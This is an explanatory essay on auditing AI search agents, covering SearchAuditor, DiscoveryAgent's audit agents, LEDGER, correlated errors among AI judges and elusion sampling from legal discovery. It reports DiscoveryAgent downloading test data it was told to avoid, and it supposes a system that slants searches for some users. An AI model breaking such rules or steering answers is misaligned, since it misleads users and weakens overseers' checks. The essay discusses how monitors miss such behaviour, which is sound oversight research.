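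A question about fasting is harder for someone else to check. The record might name the user's illness and drugs, so the user may not want to publish it. If the system slants its searches only for people whose profile mentions insulin, others who repeat the question will get fair searches and may decide that the original complaint was wrong. Readers also raise many false alarms, so someone would need to investigate the complaints in a public collection.

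A consumer organisation could avoid some of these problems by creating test accounts with different profiles and asking each the same questions. It could also accept records from users in confidence and remove personal details before publishing anything. Both would take staff and money, and the organisation would still see only a small share of all searches.

### Finding where a failed search went wrong

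An automated auditor could read far more records, including ones that users would never publish. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to diagnose searches that ended in a wrong answer. The researchers tested it on 1,243 failed attempts by eight models to answer difficult questions with known answers. The average attempt contained 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

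In one of these runs, an agent looked for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways, although no such cube exists. It noted early on that 1,729 is not a cube, but still gave 1,729 as its answer.

The auditor receives the question, the wrong answer and the record, including the agent's written reasoning. It is told that the answer is wrong but isn't given the right one, and it can't search the web. It works in four steps.

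1. One model reads the record three times, with different instructions. One reading is general. Another works backwards from each requirement in the question to the point where the agent accepted something it hadn't checked. The remaining reading goes forwards and looks for the earliest decision that put the search on the wrong path.
2. A program lists the disagreements between the three reports and copies the original messages around each suspected decision.
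3. The model compares the reports with those messages and chooses one critical step and one of six causes, such as failing to look for key evidence. It may side with a single report against the other two.
4. The model writes instructions for repairing the search from that step.

The table compares this method with a single reading of the record. Both used GPT-5.5. The costs are averages from a sample of 100 runs.

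| | Single reading | SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact critical step | 38.3% | 44.9% |
| Step within the range the labellers accepted | 51.9% | 58.7% |
| Correct cause | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| Acceptable step and correct cause | 32.9% | 38.1% |
| Acceptable step, correct cause and adequate repair | 26.6% | 32.3% |
| Time per audit | 39 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Tokens read per audit | 69,000 | 276,000 |

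SearchAuditor was better on every measure but processed four times as much text. Its accuracy in identifying causes was about twice the 27% it would have achieved by always naming the most common cause. The share of fully successful audits fell to 24.6% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 18.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The human labels are uncertain too. Four of the researchers divided the runs between them, so only one person labelled each run, with suggestions from another AI model. The results therefore don't show how often two people would have chosen the same step.

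The audits had some practical value. Liang and colleagues restarted 213 failed runs by one model, Kimi-K2.6, from the step the auditor had identified and gave the model the repair instructions. This corrected 17.4% of the runs, compared with 9.4% when the model started again from the beginning. Instructions from a single reading corrected only 4.2%. Following a poor audit was therefore worse than starting again, perhaps because the model kept the notes that had misled it.

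### Does an auditor work when nobody knows of a problem?

SearchAuditor always has to name a critical step and a cause, so it couldn't report that a fair search had nothing wrong with it. It could help a user who already knew that an answer about fasting was mistaken, but it isn't designed to help other users decide whether to doubt the answer.

Liang and colleagues also excluded runs in which several errors were equally serious. A slanted search could easily be such a run, with five slightly loaded queries and no single point where it went wrong.

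DiscoveryAgent (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) is an AI system for scientific data analysis that saves its conversations, code and results at every step. Its audit agents are AI models that search these files. In a test, the agents didn't know which claims were false. They could read the files but could not change them or use the internet.

The researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them, for example by changing a number or removing a stated limitation. The auditor had to mark each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different sets of corrupted claims and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

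F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, precision is the share of flagged claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the auditor flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the model probably flagged few claims when it had no record to check them against.

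How the record was organised also mattered. When the researchers repeated the test with records from two other systems, the auditors did worse. In one case, the report had dropped a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it, and the auditors missed the omission. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments. Leaving the risk of low blood sugar out of an answer about fasting would be a similar omission.

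Queen and colleagues also asked eight people to spend up to an hour looking for 36 errors planted in a research paper. Four had the paper and the code but could not use AI tools, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the saved record and an audit agent, and they found an average of 3.5.

The difference is large, but even the second group found only about a tenth of the errors. One group had both the audit agent and the record and the other had neither, so the study can't show how much each one helped. The main paper calls the whole system expensive but doesn't give a cost per audit.

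The audit agents also helped find a problem that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. An audit agent identified when this happened, and the researchers went back to an earlier version and continued with stricter controls. This is closer to finding steering, because DiscoveryAgent had broken a rule about how to do the work.

But the planted errors all misrepresented the work in the record, and an answer can be slanted without doing that. An auditor that checked each claim about fasting against its source could approve every sentence without considering the 20 unfavourable pages.

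A test for steering would need both slanted and fair searches, including fair ones on questions where the evidence favours one side. Researchers could produce the slanted searches by telling an agent to look for support for one answer. They would also need to report how many fair searches the auditor wrongly flagged, because false alarms would outnumber correct ones if steering were rare.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

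Some tools make the record easier to search and leave the judgement to a person. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that runs beside an AI agent and builds a diagram of its work.

Ordinary software first copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these into steps and the steps into phases, and adds links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original material. For a claim that fasting lowers blood sugar, the links might lead to a trial report, then to the search that found it.

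Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two tasks, an analysis of air-quality data and an addition to a code library. In the first, a reviewer could trace the reported daily pollution pattern to the tables and plot behind it, and see that the agent's first program had failed and needed repair. Kim and colleagues don't compare the links with human labels, so the accuracy of the links is unknown, and they don't report what the diagrams cost. They acknowledge that the model can get the links wrong, which is why reviewers can always open the original records.

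The larger problem in detecting a slanted search is that the reviewer starts from the claims in the answer. The 32 discarded pages on fasting support none of those claims, so the reviewer will never reach them by following links back. A tool like LEDGER would also need to list the pages not linked to any claim.

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording such rejections. It lists "What was discarded?" among the questions a reader should be able to answer from a scientific agent's record, because negative results could otherwise disappear. Someone would still have to examine the rejected material.

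### When the auditor has the same blind spots

An auditor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the searching model treats average blood sugar after twelve weeks as the obvious measure of success. An auditor built on the same model may do the same and approve an answer that ignores low blood sugar. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes this risk for clinical text, where a GPT-based judge may give high scores to another GPT model's errors because neither model can recognise them.

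Using several auditors helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges made the same errors. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

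where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With 100 judges and the same correlation, the result would be only 4.6, and no number of judges could raise it above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even more overlap. Nine leading models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. The best single model did at least as well as the whole panel in every condition. Auditing searches is a different task, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but agreement between several AI auditors is weaker evidence than it looks.

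Choosing a model from another company should help somewhat, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors. But it also finds that more accurate models share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Switching companies may therefore help less as models improve.

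Different instructions can also help, even with the same model. SearchAuditor fully succeeded in 31.7% of 300 sampled runs when its three readings used different procedures, and in 27.3% when all three used the general one. When a simple vote replaced the comparison with the original messages, the success rate fell from 31.7% to 25.3%. These differences are only 13 and 19 runs, but they suggest that auditors should settle disagreements by looking at the evidence.

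SearchAuditor and the read-only audit agents have no internet access. This keeps their tests repeatable, but it also means they can check only the material they receive. If the log is incomplete, even an auditor with no blind spots of its own could wrongly approve the search. The table shows what different kinds of independence could add to a check of the fasting answer.

| Change | What it could reveal | What it could still miss |
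|---|---|---|
| Another company's model reads the same record | a one-sided choice that the first model considers normal | errors both models share, and anything missing from the record |
| The same queries go to another search index | trials the first provider ranked low or didn't index | risks that no query covered |
| The auditor writes fresh queries before seeing the answer | risks the first system never searched for | topics the auditor also fails to consider |
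| A diabetes specialist reviews a sample of records | errors that AI models have in common | problems outside the sample |

When steering is suspected, running new queries on a different index is probably more useful than getting another opinion on the same pages, because it can bring in new evidence. Five searches would cost five cents at Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000, plus the cost of the text the model reads.

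Fair searches on different systems often return different pages, so the auditor should look for an important page that the answer omits, not just for a different list. Using another company's model or index also gives that company the user's queries, which may be private.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and which errors they share. For search audits, specialists could label perhaps 100 records as fair or slanted, and developers could choose auditors by how well their judgments match those labels. Without such a set, a mistake shared by several auditors could go unnoticed for years because they would all agree.

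### Checking discarded results with a random sample

An auditor checking thousands of answers can't have a specialist read every discarded page. Lawyers in US lawsuits have a similar problem. Each side must search its own files for relevant documents and hand them over, and the documents the search leaves behind, which lawyers call the null set, can be too many to read.

In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set (the documents identified as non-relevant) and count how many are relevant. The court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* defines elusion as the fraction of those documents that are in fact relevant.

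Suppose an auditor draws 300 discarded results at random from many answers and finds no important page among them. If the true share of important pages is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the discarded results are important. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives this figure, provided the sample is fairly large and contains no important page. The bound would rise to about 1.6% if the sample contained one important page, and to about 2.1% if it contained two.

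Even if at most 1% of discarded pages are important, the share of answers missing an important page could be much higher. If 1,000 answers each had 32 discarded pages, as in the fasting example, 1% of the total would be 320 pages. If each of those belonged to a different answer, nearly a third of the answers would have left out an important page.

Whether 1% is acceptable also depends on how many important pages the system used. If the 1,000 answers missed 320 important pages and cited 800, they used about 71% of the important pages that the searches returned, but if they cited only 100, they used about 24%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that sampling only the null set can make a review look more complete than it is, and recommends sampling the accepted documents too.

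An auditor can also set a target first and work out the sample size from it, as ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* suggests for legal reviews. If the answers cited 800 important pages and the auditor wanted to show that these were at least 90% of all the important pages, it could allow only 89 missed pages, or 0.28% of the 32,000. To rule out a higher share, it would need to check a random sample of about 1,080 of those pages and find no important ones.

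For a single answer, sampling is much less useful. If one of the 32 discarded pages on fasting is important, a random sample of ten has only a 31% chance of including it. Skimming all 32 titles and reading the most promising pages would be better.

The test also relies on the reviewer recognising important pages. If a reviewer recognises 80% of them, the upper bound after a clean sample rises from 1% to about 1.2%. But if an AI reviewer overlooks the same kinds of important pages as the model that discarded them, a clean sample gives no evidence of how many such pages were discarded. A specialist should therefore read at least part of the sample.

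A random sample can also miss a slant that affects only a few subjects. If 1% of the discarded pages concern diabetes, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. An auditor worried about medical answers should sample the discarded medical pages separately.

Missed pages also differ in what they add. One may repeat a trial that the answer already cites, and another may be the only page that warns about insulin. In *FOMO*, Roitblat (2021) examines legal reviews by the topics they find as well as the number of documents. An auditor of search records could similarly check whether the discarded pages contain any risk or result the answer omits.

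If a sample does contain relevant documents, the two sides may disagree about whether to search further. In a patent case about a cooling fan worn around the neck, Deal Genius handed over two documents after reviewing a sample of its null set. According to the ruling published by FindLaw, its opponent, O2COOL, then asked for another search of the null set, and Deal Genius refused.

### Results that no query returned

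Lawyers have an advantage over anyone auditing a web search because they can sample documents that no search term found. According to the law firm Sidley, the null set in the cooling-fan case included both these documents and those that reviewers had read and rejected. The documents that no search term found were available to sample because the company held the whole collection.

A search record contains only pages that the queries returned. An auditor could therefore read all 32 discarded pages on fasting, find nothing important and still not know that the search had missed the risk of low blood sugar.

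If a counter-query about that risk finds a good trial that the original search didn't return, the gap is real, whatever the elusion test showed. If it finds nothing new, the auditor has some reassurance but can't put a percentage on it, because the results of a chosen query aren't a random sample of the web.
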